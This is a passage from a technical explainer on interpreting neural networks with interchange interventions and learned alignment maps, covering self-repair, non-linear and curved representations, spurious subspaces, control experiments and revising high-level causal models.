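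### Patching several sites together

A network may store a variable in more than one place. Suppose two sites both hold S and a later layer uses their average. Copying S=2 into one site leaves S=8 in the other, so the average is 5 and the output is 11. Patching both sites gives the predicted output of 8.

Ten candidate sites form 45 pairs and 1,023 combinations in total, so it usually takes fewer runs to patch all ten at once and, if that works, leave out one site at a time to find which ones matter. But patching enough sites replaces the whole computation and gives the source answer. The joint patch should therefore turn 14 into 8 with the source (1,1,0). A result of 2, the source answer, means that the patch copied c as well.

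Different operations may also use different copies of the variable. Ma and colleagues compared networks in which every later operation reads one shared code with networks in which each operation has its own. They built 16 small transformers of four known types, and their method identified 14 correctly. Both errors were on networks with separate codes, one of which it labelled as shared. A researcher who patches one copy and asks only one follow-up question could also mistake separate codes for a shared one. Asking several different questions about the variable is a simple check, because a patch that misses some copies may change only some of the answers.

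### When later layers compensate

Researchers often measure a component's importance by ablating it, which means replacing its output with zeros, an average or a value from an unrelated input. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when one attention layer of a language model is ablated, another can compensate. This effect, also called self-repair, occurred even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

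Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it for single attention heads, the units that move information between token positions. A head's direct effect is the amount that its output adds to the correct token's logit without passing through later components. Their measure is

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If ablating a head removes a direct effect of 0.5 but lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Researchers found self-repair in many later layers of several model families, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes the later components overcorrected, and the model did better without the head.

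The three heads that write the correct name in GPT-2 small's "Mary and John" task are an extreme case. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three changes the logit difference between the two names, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads take over. Removing the backups too does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

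An interchange intervention can have the same problem. Suppose the map correctly identifies the three heads that carry the name in natural runs, and a researcher replaces their outputs with those from a prompt about other people. If the backups become active, they can still read "Mary" from the base prompt and restore it. The intervention then fails even though the map is right about natural runs. A backup that is completely inactive in natural runs is also a hidden pathway, so the failure fits both the explanation that the map is wrong and the explanation that the intervention pushed the network off-distribution.

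A component in a later layer can undo the swap only if it gets the old value of S from somewhere other than the patched site, such as another copy or the original tokens. If it gets S only from the patched site, it responds to the new value just as it would in a natural run with that value.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much apparent self-repair is of the ordinary kind. In their account, some components already oppose a signal in natural runs, and removing the signal simply removes the opposition. They tested this on true-or-false questions in four language models by swapping an activation a little at a time:

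$$a(\lambda)=\frac{a(x)+a(x')}{2}-\frac{\lambda}{2}\big(a(x')-a(x)\big)$$

The activation has its base value at λ=1 and its source value at λ=−1, as in a complete interchange intervention. A backup that switches on only after a loss should stay flat and then rise, while a component with a fixed response should follow a straight line. Of 81 later directions that the swap could reach, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of these opposed the signal. Lines fitted at three values of λ also predicted the responses at two intermediate values, with a median error of 9% of each direction's range.

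Ahmad and colleagues also tested the name task, where seven of the ten heads they could reach followed the line and opposed the signal. This conflicts with the description of backup heads as dormant, at least for those seven. When an intervention fails, it matters in practice whether a later component restored the base value, regardless of what that component was doing before.

Gong and colleagues look for backup components by measuring how much the output changes when they remove a candidate head, with and without the primary heads present. They rank candidates by how much this effect grows when the primary heads are removed. The ranking separated the eight known backups from the other heads with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best measure that used only the intact model. They also prove that, in the intact model, a perfectly dormant backup can produce the same measurements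 as an irrelevant component.

To adapt this to an interchange intervention, a researcher can look for later heads whose removal affects the output much more after the swap than before it. Two tests can check whether these heads caused the failure. One patches them from the source run along with the original site. The other repeats the swap but holds them at their base outputs, so any that were inactive before stay inactive. If either test gives the predicted output, compensation is a likely cause. The researcher shouldn't freeze every later component, because S has to pass through some of them to affect the answer. The evidence from Gong and colleagues comes from removing heads, so the adapted version still needs testing on swaps with known results.

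Blocking only the direct connection to a backup may not be enough, because the signal that triggers the backup can take an indirect route. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that completely removing a set of heads in Pythia-410M activated the backups, but removing only those heads' direct contribution to selected later heads did not.

### A variable stored by magnitude

Sometimes no choice of site or subspace works because the network doesn't store the variable in a subspace. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) reports such a case in gated recurrent units (GRUs). These networks read a sequence one token at a time and keep everything they remember in a single list of numbers, the state. The GRUs had to read up to nine random tokens, each drawn from a set of 30 symbols, and then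 repeat them. During the repetition, each GRU received its own previous output as input.

The high-level model had one variable for the token at each position. These variables had to be in the GRU's final state after reading the input, because the GRU repeated the sequence from that state alone. Csordás and colleagues used a version of DAS that learned both the rotation and which dimensions belonged to each position. They also tried variables for pairs of neighbouring tokens. An intervention counted as a success only if the GRU produced the whole predicted sequence.

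| Size of the state | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Linear map, single tokens | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Linear map, pairs of tokens | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Magnitude-based map | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The two smallest networks did the task almost perfectly, yet both linear maps failed on them. Csordás and colleagues then noticed that the gates letting new tokens into the state closed gradually over the sequence. This suggested that the networks represent each symbol by a fixed direction and its position by the vector's magnitude.

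In a toy version, the network multiplies the first token by 1 and each later token by 0.4 times the previous token's factor, then adds the results. The sequence (A,B) becomes A+0.4B, and (B,A) becomes B+0.4A. To repeat a sequence, the network outputs the strongest token, subtracts it from the sum, and continues with the next strongest.

No linear subspace isolates the second position in this code. Changing (A,B) to (A,C) changes the state by 0.4(C−B), and a patch for the second position has to copy all of that change. It has to copy none of the change from (B,A) to (C,A), which is C−B. These two changes have the same direction, and a subspace patch copies the same fraction of every change in a given direction, so it can't do both.

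The magnitude-based map learns a vector for each symbol and a scale for each position. To replace one symbol with another, it adds the difference between their vectors, scaled for that position. In the 64-unit network this worked 87% of the time, compared with 21% when the exponential and linear terms of the scale were fixed instead of learned.

Another experiment makes it unlikely that the linear search was too weak for a small network. Csordás and colleagues trained other GRUs that didn't receive their own outputs while repeating the tokens, which prevented them from removing one token at a time. In these networks, the linear map for pairs of tokens reached 0.95 with 64 units. It reached only 0.18 with 48 units, but that network was also worse at the task, so the control is convincing only for the 64-unit network.

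The magnitude-based map also reached 0.94 in the largest network, where the linear map was perfect, so its success doesn't prove that a network stores tokens by magnitude. More generally, a flexible enough map can fit almost any algorithm. The evidence for magnitude encoding is strong in the small networks because the linear maps failed, the control worked, and the gates showed how the code arises. Csordás and colleagues didn't test whether the same code occurs in transformers.

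### Curved features

Other non-linear features may still fit inside a linear subspace. Suppose a network represents a value as an angle θ, with two activations, cos θ and sin θ. Copying only one activation from another run usually gives a point off the circle, but copying both gives the point on the circle at the new angle. DAS would therefore fail with a one-dimensional subspace but succeed with a two-dimensional one.

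*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) studies a language model that tracks how many characters it has written on a line. The model's activations for successive counts form a curve. The researchers replaced the count in a six-dimensional subspace, at three neighbouring layers and the last two tokens at once, and this was enough to change where the model broke the line. A researcher who patched only one dimension at one site could have missed the variable.

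Curvature is a bigger problem when an intervention moves activations in a straight line. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), a model's activations for distributions with means from 300 to 700 lie on a curve. Moving activations straight from one group to another produced predictions far from the intended distribution, while moving them along the curve produced closer predictions. An interchange intervention that copies the entire curved feature avoids this problem because it replaces one natural value with another. A partial swap, like the intermediate steps of Ahmad and colleagues, can move activations off the curve, so its failure is little evidence about whether the complete swap works.

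### When no map at a site can work

The searches so far can rule out only the maps they try, but one test can rule out every map at a site, linear or not. If two inputs produce exactly the same activations there but have different values of S, then S isn't at that site, because an alignment map is a function and must give both inputs the same value.

In a transformer that reads from left to right, this test rules out all positions before the inputs first differ. For example, the inputs (5,3,6) and (5,1,6) give identical activations at the first digit in every layer, so S can't be there. The test rarely applies at later positions, because the result of Nikolaou and colleagues implies that different prompts almost never give identical activations. It is more useful in small networks with ReLU units. For example, a unit that computes ReLU(a+b−9) outputs 0 for both S=2 and S=8, so it can't carry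 S by itself.

Nearly identical activations can still encode different values. In the toy code of Csordás and colleagues, the last of nine tokens is scaled by 0.4⁸, or about 0.0007 times the scale of the first, and the network can still recover it. A full-vector patch between two nearly equal activations tests whether later layers use the small difference.

Identical activations across a whole layer can even refute the algorithm. Suppose the first layer of an ordinary layered network gives the same activations for (5,3,6) and (5,4,5). The network can still answer both correctly because both total 14. But S is 8 in one and 9 in the other, and later layers can't recover a difference that the first layer has removed. No layer after the input can therefore represent S, so the network can't be adding a and b first and then c.

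### When failed searches count against the algorithm

Without such a proof, how strongly a failed search counts against the algorithm depends on how likely the search was to find a correct map. Let p be the probability that the search would have succeeded if the algorithm were right, and assume it never succeeds when the algorithm is wrong. A failure then multiplies the odds that the algorithm is right by 1−p. Starting from even odds, a failed search with p=0.9 lowers them to 1 to 10, while one with p=0.3 lowers them only to 7 to 10.

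A researcher can roughly estimate p by running the same search on similar networks known to contain the variable. Searching the original network for a value it must contain, such as an input digit, is easier but less informative, because an input may be simpler to find than a computed value. Failure starts to count against the algorithm when these controls succeed, the search covers every site the scan identified, larger subspaces and restarts no longer help, and joint patches also fail. Even then, it counts only against versions of the algorithm that store the variable in a form the search could have found.

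The search for the carry in Olmo-3 does not meet this standard. Dalton also trained a version of DAS that learns the size of the subspace. He ran it at four layers and two positions, and tried three starting points at the best site. The final subspaces covered about half of the dimensions. On 64 new pairs, intervening on them produced the predicted answer in 1.6% of cases for an early training checkpoint and 12.5% for the final one. Yet linear classifiers predicted the incoming carry from the last prompt token with 71–74% accuracy, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value.

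This shows that information about the carry is present, but not that the model uses it. Dalton leaves several explanations open, including a carry spread over several sites, a non-linear code, the wrong intervention sites, poor optimisation and a high-level model that doesn't fit. Later layers might also recompute the carry after a patch, because the original digits remain in the prompt. Joint patches and a control with a variable known to be present would help narrow these down.

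## How far to trust an alignment map refitted after a failure

If an alignment map fails and a researcher searches until another map makes the interventions succeed, that success is strong evidence for the algorithm only if the search would probably have failed with a wrong one. If the search succeeds with probability p when the algorithm is right and probability q when it is wrong, a success multiplies the odds that the algorithm is right by p/q. With p=0.9 and q=0.1, even odds become 9 to 1. With q=0.8, they become only 9 to 8.

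Each extra site, restart or dimension makes the search more likely to find the right map, but it also raises q. If the researcher allows very flexible maps, q can approach 1, and then a success is no evidence for the algorithm.

### Why a perfect map always exists

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if an alignment map can be any one-to-one function, some map gives an IIA of 100% for any network and any algorithm that solves the same task. They make five assumptions:

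- One could list all possible inputs one after another, as with text or digital images.
- Different inputs give different activations in every layer.
- For every layer and every possible answer, some activations at that layer make the network give that answer.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to give each variable its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron per layer to spare.
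- The network answers every input correctly.

The results of Nikolaou and colleagues make the second assumption plausible for transformers, but it can fail in small networks with ReLU units. The third can fail in language models with large vocabularies, where some tokens might never be the top prediction, although this seems to be rare.

The proof builds the map layer by layer. In the three-digit task, a layer has one natural state for each of the thousand inputs. The map encodes each state as several numbers, any one of which identifies the input. Because the input determines S, the first number can stand for S.

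An interchange intervention takes the first number from the source's code and the rest from the base's. With (1,1,0) as the source and (5,3,6) as the base, the new code identifies both inputs. No input produces this code, so the map can translate it back into any activations that no other code uses. The algorithm predicts 8, so the map translates the code into activations that make the network output 8. Uncountably many activations produce each answer, but there are only countably many possible swaps, so unused activations are always available.

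The proof holds whether or not the network adds a and b first. An algorithm that adds b and c first predicts 6 for the same swap, and another map can produce activations that make the network output 6. In both cases, the map already contains the answer, and the network only outputs it.

A researcher who allows only linear alignment maps may miss variables that the network stores non-linearly, but one who allows any map can confirm every algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Nobody has a principled rule for deciding which non-linear maps to allow.

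### Perfect scores on untrained networks

Gradient descent might never find the map in the proof, so Sutter, Minder and colleagues also trained three kinds of map. The first aligns variables with whole neurons, and the second is the rotation that DAS normally uses. The third is a reversible neural network, which can transform activations in complicated, nonlinear ways but still has an exact inverse.

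They began with the object-matching task of Geiger and colleagues, where rotations again scored much lower in the third layer. Reversible networks scored nearly perfectly in every layer, both for an algorithm that computes the two equalities first and for one that computes only the left equality first, so their scores can't show which algorithm the network uses or where it stores the equalities.

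Reversible networks failed to fit a third algorithm, which copies the first object and then computes the answer in one step. Its IIA stayed at around 50%, which is chance. Sutter, Minder and colleagues suspect that the map was too small, because further experiments suggested that the activations do contain the first object's identity. A flexible search can therefore succeed with a wrong algorithm and still miss a variable that is present.

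The most complex map reached an IIA of over 80% for the algorithm with two equalities in the best of five runs on a randomly initialised version of the network. The theorem doesn't cover this case because an untrained network can't do the task. The map presumably learned part of the task itself.

The next experiment used the "Mary and John" task and Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The high-level model had one variable, indicating which of the two names the sentence repeats. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters had learned the task. But reversible networks reached perfect IIA on randomly initialised models of every size.

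The largest model began to learn the task around step 3,000, but maps with eight layers were nearly perfect at every step, including before training. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later in training. Rotations roughly followed the model's accuracy on the task and came close to perfect only when it was fully trained.

This is some reason to trust rotations more than flexible maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues share that intuition but say they can't justify it formally. They also found that rotations sometimes gave an IIA above the network's accuracy, which could mean that rotations learn part of the task too. But swaps that correct errors could also explain this, as with Alpaca.

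### What the theorem leaves open

The map in the theorem's proof is an extreme case of overfitting, since building it requires knowing every input and every swap in advance. The theorem doesn't show that a researcher can learn a perfect map from limited data, or that a learned map will work on new inputs.

The trained maps worked on test sentences that weren't in the training data. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues found that IIA was low when the training and test sentences had no names in common. The maps had apparently learned something about the particular names instead of a general way to change which name the sentence repeats.

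One could also defend linear maps on empirical grounds. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, note that no pretrained language model was then known to store a causal variable non-linearly. The GRUs of Csordás and colleagues are not a counterexample, because they were small networks trained only to repeat sequences. However, most researchers have searched with linear maps, which makes the lack of examples less persuasive.

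### The dispute over dormant directions

Linear maps can also succeed for the wrong reason. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how a subspace patch can combine two directions that are unrelated in natural runs. One is a disconnected direction, which varies with the variable but isn't used by later layers. The other is a dormant direction, which hardly varies in natural runs but would change the output if moved.

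Suppose, for example, that a site has two activations. The first always equals S, but no later layer reads it. The second is always 0, and later layers add twice its value to the answer. The S that the network uses is elsewhere.

The site holds (8,0) for the base (5,3,6) and (2,0) for the source (1,1,0). A full-vector patch installs (2,0), which changes only the first activation. Later layers don't use that activation, so the output stays at 14. But DAS can choose the direction halfway between the two activations. The difference between the runs is (−6,0), and its component along that direction is (−3,−3), so the patched site holds (5,−3). Later layers add 2×(−3) to 14 and get 8, as predicted. The same calculation works for every pair, so IIA is 100%.

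Larger subspaces don't avoid the problem. Makelov, Lange and Nanda point out that one can extend the misleading direction into a larger subspace by adding directions along which activations barely vary with the variable, and a space with many dimensions probably contains many such directions.

According to *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that a network's real representation of a variable may lie partly in directions that later layers ignore, so a patch that uses such directions isn't necessarily misleading.

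Suppose both activations equal S and later layers read only the first. Natural states now lie along the halfway direction. Patching it changes (8,8) to (2,2), the natural state for S=2, and the output is 8. The direction is the same as before and still lies partly along an activation that later layers ignore, but the patch now changes the activations just as a natural change in S would.

The dispute also depends on what counts as a cause. If a causal variable is anything that produces the predicted outputs under intervention, the first patch finds one. But the patch is misleading for someone who wants to know how the network handles real inputs, because its effect comes from an activation that is always 0 in natural runs. Makelov, Lange and Nanda are right that a perfect IIA can't rule out this problem, though an ignored component isn't enough to prove it, as Wu, Geiger and colleagues point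 out.

A full-vector patch separates the two examples. It leaves the output at 14 in the first and changes it to 8 in the second.

### Comparing a learned subspace with the full vector

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, recommend this comparison for every learned subspace. Let Δ be the difference between the source and base activations, and let w be the gradient, which measures how much the output changes when each activation changes slightly. For small changes, patching one direction d of unit length has the effect

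$$e(d)=(w^{\top}d)(d^{\top}\Delta)$$

while a full-vector patch has the effect wᵀΔ. The effects of a complete set of perpendicular directions add up to the effect of the full vector. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the full vector only if the others together push the output back. In the first example, w is (0,2) and Δ is (−6,0). The halfway direction contributes −6, the direction perpendicular to it contributes +6, and the full vector has no effect.

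Tanyel and Ayvaz then tested DAS at 18,221 combinations of task, layer and sentence region in six small language models. At 4,630 of these, patching the full vector did not significantly shift the output towards the source answer, even when they patched the region together with another in the same layer. DAS still found a direction with a significantly larger effect at 4,300 of those 4,630. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of replacing the whole input.

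The training objective seems to cause much of this excess. DAS normally minimizes cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the patch makes the predicted answer more likely. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained DAS to match the effect of the full-vector patch, the resulting patch's effects were close to that target.

In their tasks, the predicted output is always the source input's own answer. For an algorithm with several variables, the comparison needs sources that change only the target variable, as in the site scan. A large gap in favour of the subspace then suggests that the network doesn't normally use the site in this way.

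### Linear maps that join unrelated directions

A map can mislead without using a dormant direction. Sutter, Yao and colleagues describe parasite features, which connect a direction that separates inputs by one property to a direction that controls something unrelated, and both directions can be active in natural runs.

They illustrate this with a rule that no English speaker follows, in which a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine subject takes a plural one. A language model has to represent both gender and number, so a map can use the first to change the second. This is easier if the map doesn't have to be a rotation. A one-dimensional rotation reads the difference between two runs along one direction and writes it along the same one, but a general linear map can read along v and write along u:

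$$h+u\,v^{\top}(h'-h),\qquad v^{\top}u=1$$

Suppose the first activation is −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", and the second makes the model produce a singular verb when it is negative and a plural verb when it is positive. The base "The man next to the counter" has activations (−1,−1), and the same phrase with "woman" has (1,−1). With v=(1,0.5) and u=(0,2), the patch adds (0,4) to the base and gives (−1,3). The second activation is now positive, so the model continues with "are". Rotating to the halfway direction would give (0,0), which is only on the border between singular and plural.

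Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that such a linear map exists whenever one direction separates the two groups of inputs clearly enough and another steers the output. They also prove a version for rotations under stricter conditions. In Pythia-1B, they trained maps that made a subject's gender control the number of the verb. Each map was a rotation followed by an invertible linear transformation of two coordinates, so it was only slightly more flexible than a rotation alone.

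The same kind of map also seemed to find the carry in two-digit addition. Llama-3.1-8B gets over 99% of these sums right, but rotations don't find a carry that behaves as the algorithm predicts. The more flexible map controlled the carry well, so a researcher could easily take this as proof that rotations were too simple.

Three checks suggest otherwise. First, Sutter, Yao and colleagues moved prompts to different points in the map's two-dimensional plane and recorded how the answers changed. Inputs with and without a carry differed along one diagonal, but the answers changed along the other. In ordinary subject-verb agreement, however, singular inputs lay in the region that produced singular verbs, and plural inputs lay in the region that produced plural verbs.

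They then removed the two dimensions from the model, and accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. If the model relied on those dimensions for the carry, it should have failed on many of the sums that need one. The small drop isn't conclusive, though, because other components could have compensated. Finally, they showed that maps of this kind could use the difference between inputs with and without a carry to change the answer by amounts other than 10, which a real carry never does.

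Llama may still have a carry variable, perhaps stored non-linearly, as Dalton suggested for Olmo-3. But for the reasons above, success with a more flexible map wouldn't settle whether it does.

### Controls for a refitted map

A refitted map deserves more trust if the same search fails where it should fail. Each control excludes some false successes and misses others:

| Control | What it helps exclude | What it misses |
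|---|---|---|
| Same search on random networks | Maps that do the task themselves | Maps that exploit directions created by training |
| Same search for a scrambled algorithm | Maps that can fit any rule | Wrong algorithms that resemble the right one |
| New inputs | Memorised input pairs | Memorised values of the variable |
| New values of the variable | Memorised values | Dormant and parasitic directions that work for all values |
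| Complexity limit set in advance | Success from adding flexibility until something works | Linear maps that join unrelated directions |
| Rival algorithm with the same search budget | Scores that a competing algorithm also reaches | Cases where both algorithms are wrong |
| Full-vector patch at the same site | Effects that the site's natural activations don't produce | Parasite features at sites that also carry the real variable |

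The researcher should run the whole search on the random network, with the same sites, subspace sizes, restarts and training pairs. Comparing the best of 50 maps for the trained network with a single map for the random one would be unfair. A random network answers almost nothing correctly, so the researcher should reuse the pairs chosen for the trained network instead of filtering again. If the search does nearly as well on the random network, the trained network's high score is not evidence about what it learned. If the search fails on the random network, that is only moderately reassuring, because a random network is unlikely to have a direction that controls verb number.

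A scrambled algorithm is a useful control only if it changes which inputs share a value. If the high-level model stores 18−S instead of S and adjusts its final step to match, every swap still gives the same prediction, so the control tests nothing. One scramble that works is to give each combination of a and b a random number in place of its sum. If (1,1) gets 13, copying that value into (5,3,6) should give 19. A map can fit this rule only by memorising it, so the control has to use combinations of a and b that appeared in training.

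A regular but wrong rule is a harder control because a map fitted to it can generalize to new inputs. The rule that gender determines verb number is one example, and a carry that adds 7 instead of 10 would be another. If the search succeeds with such rules, IIA alone is not enough evidence for a map of the real carry.

Control tasks can also change how methods compare. CausalGym, a benchmark for finding linguistic features, subtracts each method's score on a task with arbitrary labels from its ordinary score. Tanyel and Ayvaz calculate that on the median task, DAS beat full-vector patching after this subtraction in only the two smallest of nine models, although DAS's ordinary scores were two to three times as high.

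As a numerical equivalent of the test with new names, a researcher could train the map without any input where S is 5 or 11 and then test it on those sums. But some correct maps can't pass this test. For example, the magnitude-based map for GRUs has no vector for a symbol missing from its training data. A fairer test would include every symbol in training but hold out certain combinations of symbol and position.

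The researcher has to set the complexity limit before searching for a map, or they can keep raising it until one works. The limit could allow only rotations with at most 16 dimensions, or only reversible networks with one layer. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses linear maps that can't lengthen a vector, which would restrict the amplification in the gender example. Any limit may exclude the right map, so it also helps to plot IIA against complexity for both the trained and the random network. A gap in IIA between the two networks that appears with simple maps and closes with complex ones would fit the pattern in Pythia.

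The rival algorithm should make clearly different predictions. In the three-digit task, swapping a+b and swapping b+c predict the same output for only 6.7% of all pairs, so high scores for both would be a serious warning. On a task with two possible answers, the predictions often agree by chance, so the comparison should use only pairs where they differ. In the equality task, two algorithms reached nearly perfect IIA with reversible networks, so this control would have shown that the score didn't favour either algorithm. More than one algorithm can legitimately fit a network, so a tie doesn't prove the map is spurious.

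These controls also give a rough estimate of q. If the search succeeds for two of ten wrong algorithms, q is about 0.2, and with p=0.9 a success multiplies the odds by 4.5. Ten algorithms are too few for a precise estimate. If the controls are nonsense rules, the estimate will probably be too low, because a wrong algorithm that a researcher would seriously propose shares more predictions with the right one.

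## Testing whether the high-level causal model is wrong

If IIA is still too low and the controls give no reason to suspect the map, the algorithm may be wrong. A low score doesn't show what is wrong with it. Failures are better evidence if they follow a pattern in the inputs and disappear when the researcher changes the algorithm to match that pattern.

Suppose a network adds a and b first when c is at most 4, but b and c first when c is 5 or more. A high-level model that always adds a and b first would pass on pairs of inputs with a small c and fail on most pairs with a large c. Changing the high-level model to switch order at 5 should make it correctly predict the outputs it used to get wrong.

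### Grouping inputs by which swaps succeed

Li and colleagues look for such patterns with a four-step procedure called bucketing:

1. Keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly.
2. Find a map for a high-level variable, by DAS or full-vector patching. If its IIA is above chance but far from 1, continue.
3. Swap activations between every pair of inputs in both directions, and link two inputs if both swaps succeed. Then look for large groups in which at least 98% of the possible links exist.
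4. Train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

The third step takes many runs, since 512 inputs allow 261,632 swaps. Finding the largest group in which every pair is linked is also NP-hard, so Li and colleagues use a quick approximate search. They start from each of the ten inputs with the most links and keep adding the input that leaves the group's density highest. For a group of n inputs with L links, the density is

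$$\rho = \frac{L}{n(n-1)/2}$$

They stop before the fraction of linked pairs falls below 0.98, so a group of 100 inputs, which has 4,950 pairs, can have at most 99 missing links. The largest group becomes a target bucket. They remove it, search the remaining inputs for another group, and put any inputs left at the end into a final bucket.

The classifier tests whether the buckets arose by chance in the sample. Its inputs can be human-labelled properties, which make the pattern easy to state, or sparse autoencoder features, which show whether the network itself represents the distinction.

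Large buckets rarely arise by chance. If 24% of the pairs among 512 inputs were linked at random, the largest fully linked group would usually contain only seven or eight inputs.

A patch that does nothing is a more serious problem, because it passes on every pair of inputs that have the same value of the variable. In the three-digit task, bucketing would sort the inputs by S and give an IIA of 100% within every bucket, even though the map is useless. A bucket is therefore evidence for a map only if it includes inputs with different values of the variable and the swaps between them succeed.

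### A missing variable in a logic task

Li and colleagues first tried bucketing on GPT-2 small, which they had trained to evaluate a logical formula about six tokens:

$$o_5 = (o_1 \land o_2) \lor o_3$$

Each of o₁, o₂ and o₃ depends on whether two particular tokens are the same, and each is true half the time. The variable o₄ is true when o₁ and o₂ are both true. The first high-level model had only one variable, the final answer o₅. DAS found a nearly perfect map for o₅ at the last token and one with an IIA of about 0.78 at an earlier token.

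At the earlier site, bucketing separated the inputs where o₄ is false from those where it is true. IIA was high within both buckets and low between them. This is what one would expect if the site carried only o₃. The patched network would combine o₃ from the source with o₄ from the base, whereas the high-level model takes the whole answer from the source:

| o₄ in the base | o₄ in the source | Share of all swaps | Swaps that succeed |
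|---|---|---|---|
| False | False | 56.25% | All |
| True | True | 6.25% | All |
| False | True | 18.75% | Half, where the source's o₃ is true |
| True | False | 18.75% | Half, where the source's o₃ is true |

The total IIA is 0.81, close to the reported 0.78. A patch that did nothing would score 0.53 and sort the inputs by o₅ instead of o₄.

Li and colleagues then added o₄ to the high-level model. Using DAS, they located it almost perfectly at one site and partially at an earlier one. At the earlier site, a second round of bucketing separated out the inputs where o₁ was false. They had started with a model that contained only the formula's answer and ended up with the full formula.

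Strictly speaking, the original intervention failed because of the map. A model that contains only the final answer is incomplete but not false, and mapping its variable to the last token made the intervention work. The buckets showed what the earlier site carried, and therefore which variable to add to the model.

### Entity binding fails in the middle of a list

The entity-binding task is a clearer case of an incomplete algorithm. A language model reads a list such as "John fills a cup with beer and Mary fills a glass with wine" and must answer a question like "Who filled a cup with beer?" According to the positional hypothesis, the model finds the position of the matching group of words in the list and retrieves the answer from there.

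Li and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2-2B-Instruct with lists of ten groups, which the model handled with over 98% accuracy. They patched the full vector at the last token in layer 15, and only 24% of input pairs were linked. Bucketing put questions about the first three groups and the last group in the target bucket, and questions about the middle six groups in the other.

When a classifier used only the position to select new inputs, those inputs had an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 90% and a density of 81%. A classifier that used sparse-autoencoder features selected inputs with an IIA of 98% and a density of 97%. Density is lower than IIA because a link requires both swaps to succeed.

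A patch that did nothing couldn't produce these scores. If the four positions in the target bucket are equally common, three-quarters of its pairs involve questions about different positions. Even if all the other pairs passed automatically, about 87% of the different-position pairs would have to succeed for the IIA to reach 90%.

### Adding two more retrieval mechanisms

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, had already checked each position separately and found that the positional hypothesis is weak in the middle of the list. Earlier studies had mostly used lists of two or three groups, where the hypothesis works well. With 20 groups, it accounted for only about 20% of Gemma's answers in the middle.

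Gur-Arieh and colleagues proposed two other ways in which a model could retrieve the answer. A lexical mechanism looks up the word in the question and finds its partner. A reflexive mechanism follows a pointer directly to the answer word. All three mechanisms normally predict the same answer, so the researchers designed input pairs for which the predictions differ.

For example, the base input is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?" The source input is "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?" Copying the last token's activations from the source could have four results:

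| What the network uses from the source | Copied value | Patched answer |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the group | Second | jam |
| Word in the question | Ann | ale |
| Pointer to the answer | pie | pie |
| None of these | None | tea |

Position determined most answers at both ends of the list. In the middle, the other two mechanisms had more influence, and many of the remaining answers came from groups near the copied position. The position signal was still present there but imprecise.

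The relative importance of the other two mechanisms depended on where the answer stood within its group. In "Tim loves tea", a left-to-right transformer can't copy information from "tea" back to "Tim", so a lexical lookup can't answer "Who loves tea?" In such cases the models relied on the pointer. When the answer was the last word in its group, they relied mainly on the lexical mechanism. The pattern was similar in nine models from three families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

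Gur-Arieh and colleagues then built a high-level model that combines the mechanisms. It gives the answer word in group i the logit

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal N\big(i \mid i_P,\sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf 1\{i=i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf 1\{i=i_R\}$$

The indices i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. The first term is a bell curve, so it also supports groups near i_P. Its width σ changes with the position in the list. The other terms each support a single group.

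They fitted the weights to Gemma's answers on a task about musicians, genres and instruments. The score is Jensen–Shannon similarity, which is 1 when the predicted and actual probabilities are identical and 0 when they don't overlap at all. The columns show which word in the group the question asked for:

| High-level model | First word | Middle word | Last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
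| Without the lexical mechanism | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive mechanism | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Position only, as a bell curve | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Position only, as one exact group | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| All groups equally likely | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The full model averages 0.95, while the original positional model averages 0.44, which is worse than treating all groups as equally likely. Much of the improvement comes from making the position imprecise, which alone raises the average to about 0.76. The two new mechanisms account for the rest.

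The full model has 44 fitted numbers for a list of 20 groups. Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted them to 70% of 8,000 average probability distributions, each based on 150 swaps, and calculated the scores on held-out distributions, so overfitting is unlikely to explain the good fit. But averaging removes the variation between individual swaps, so a score of 0.95 doesn't mean that the model predicts 95% of answers.

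### Combining partial algorithms

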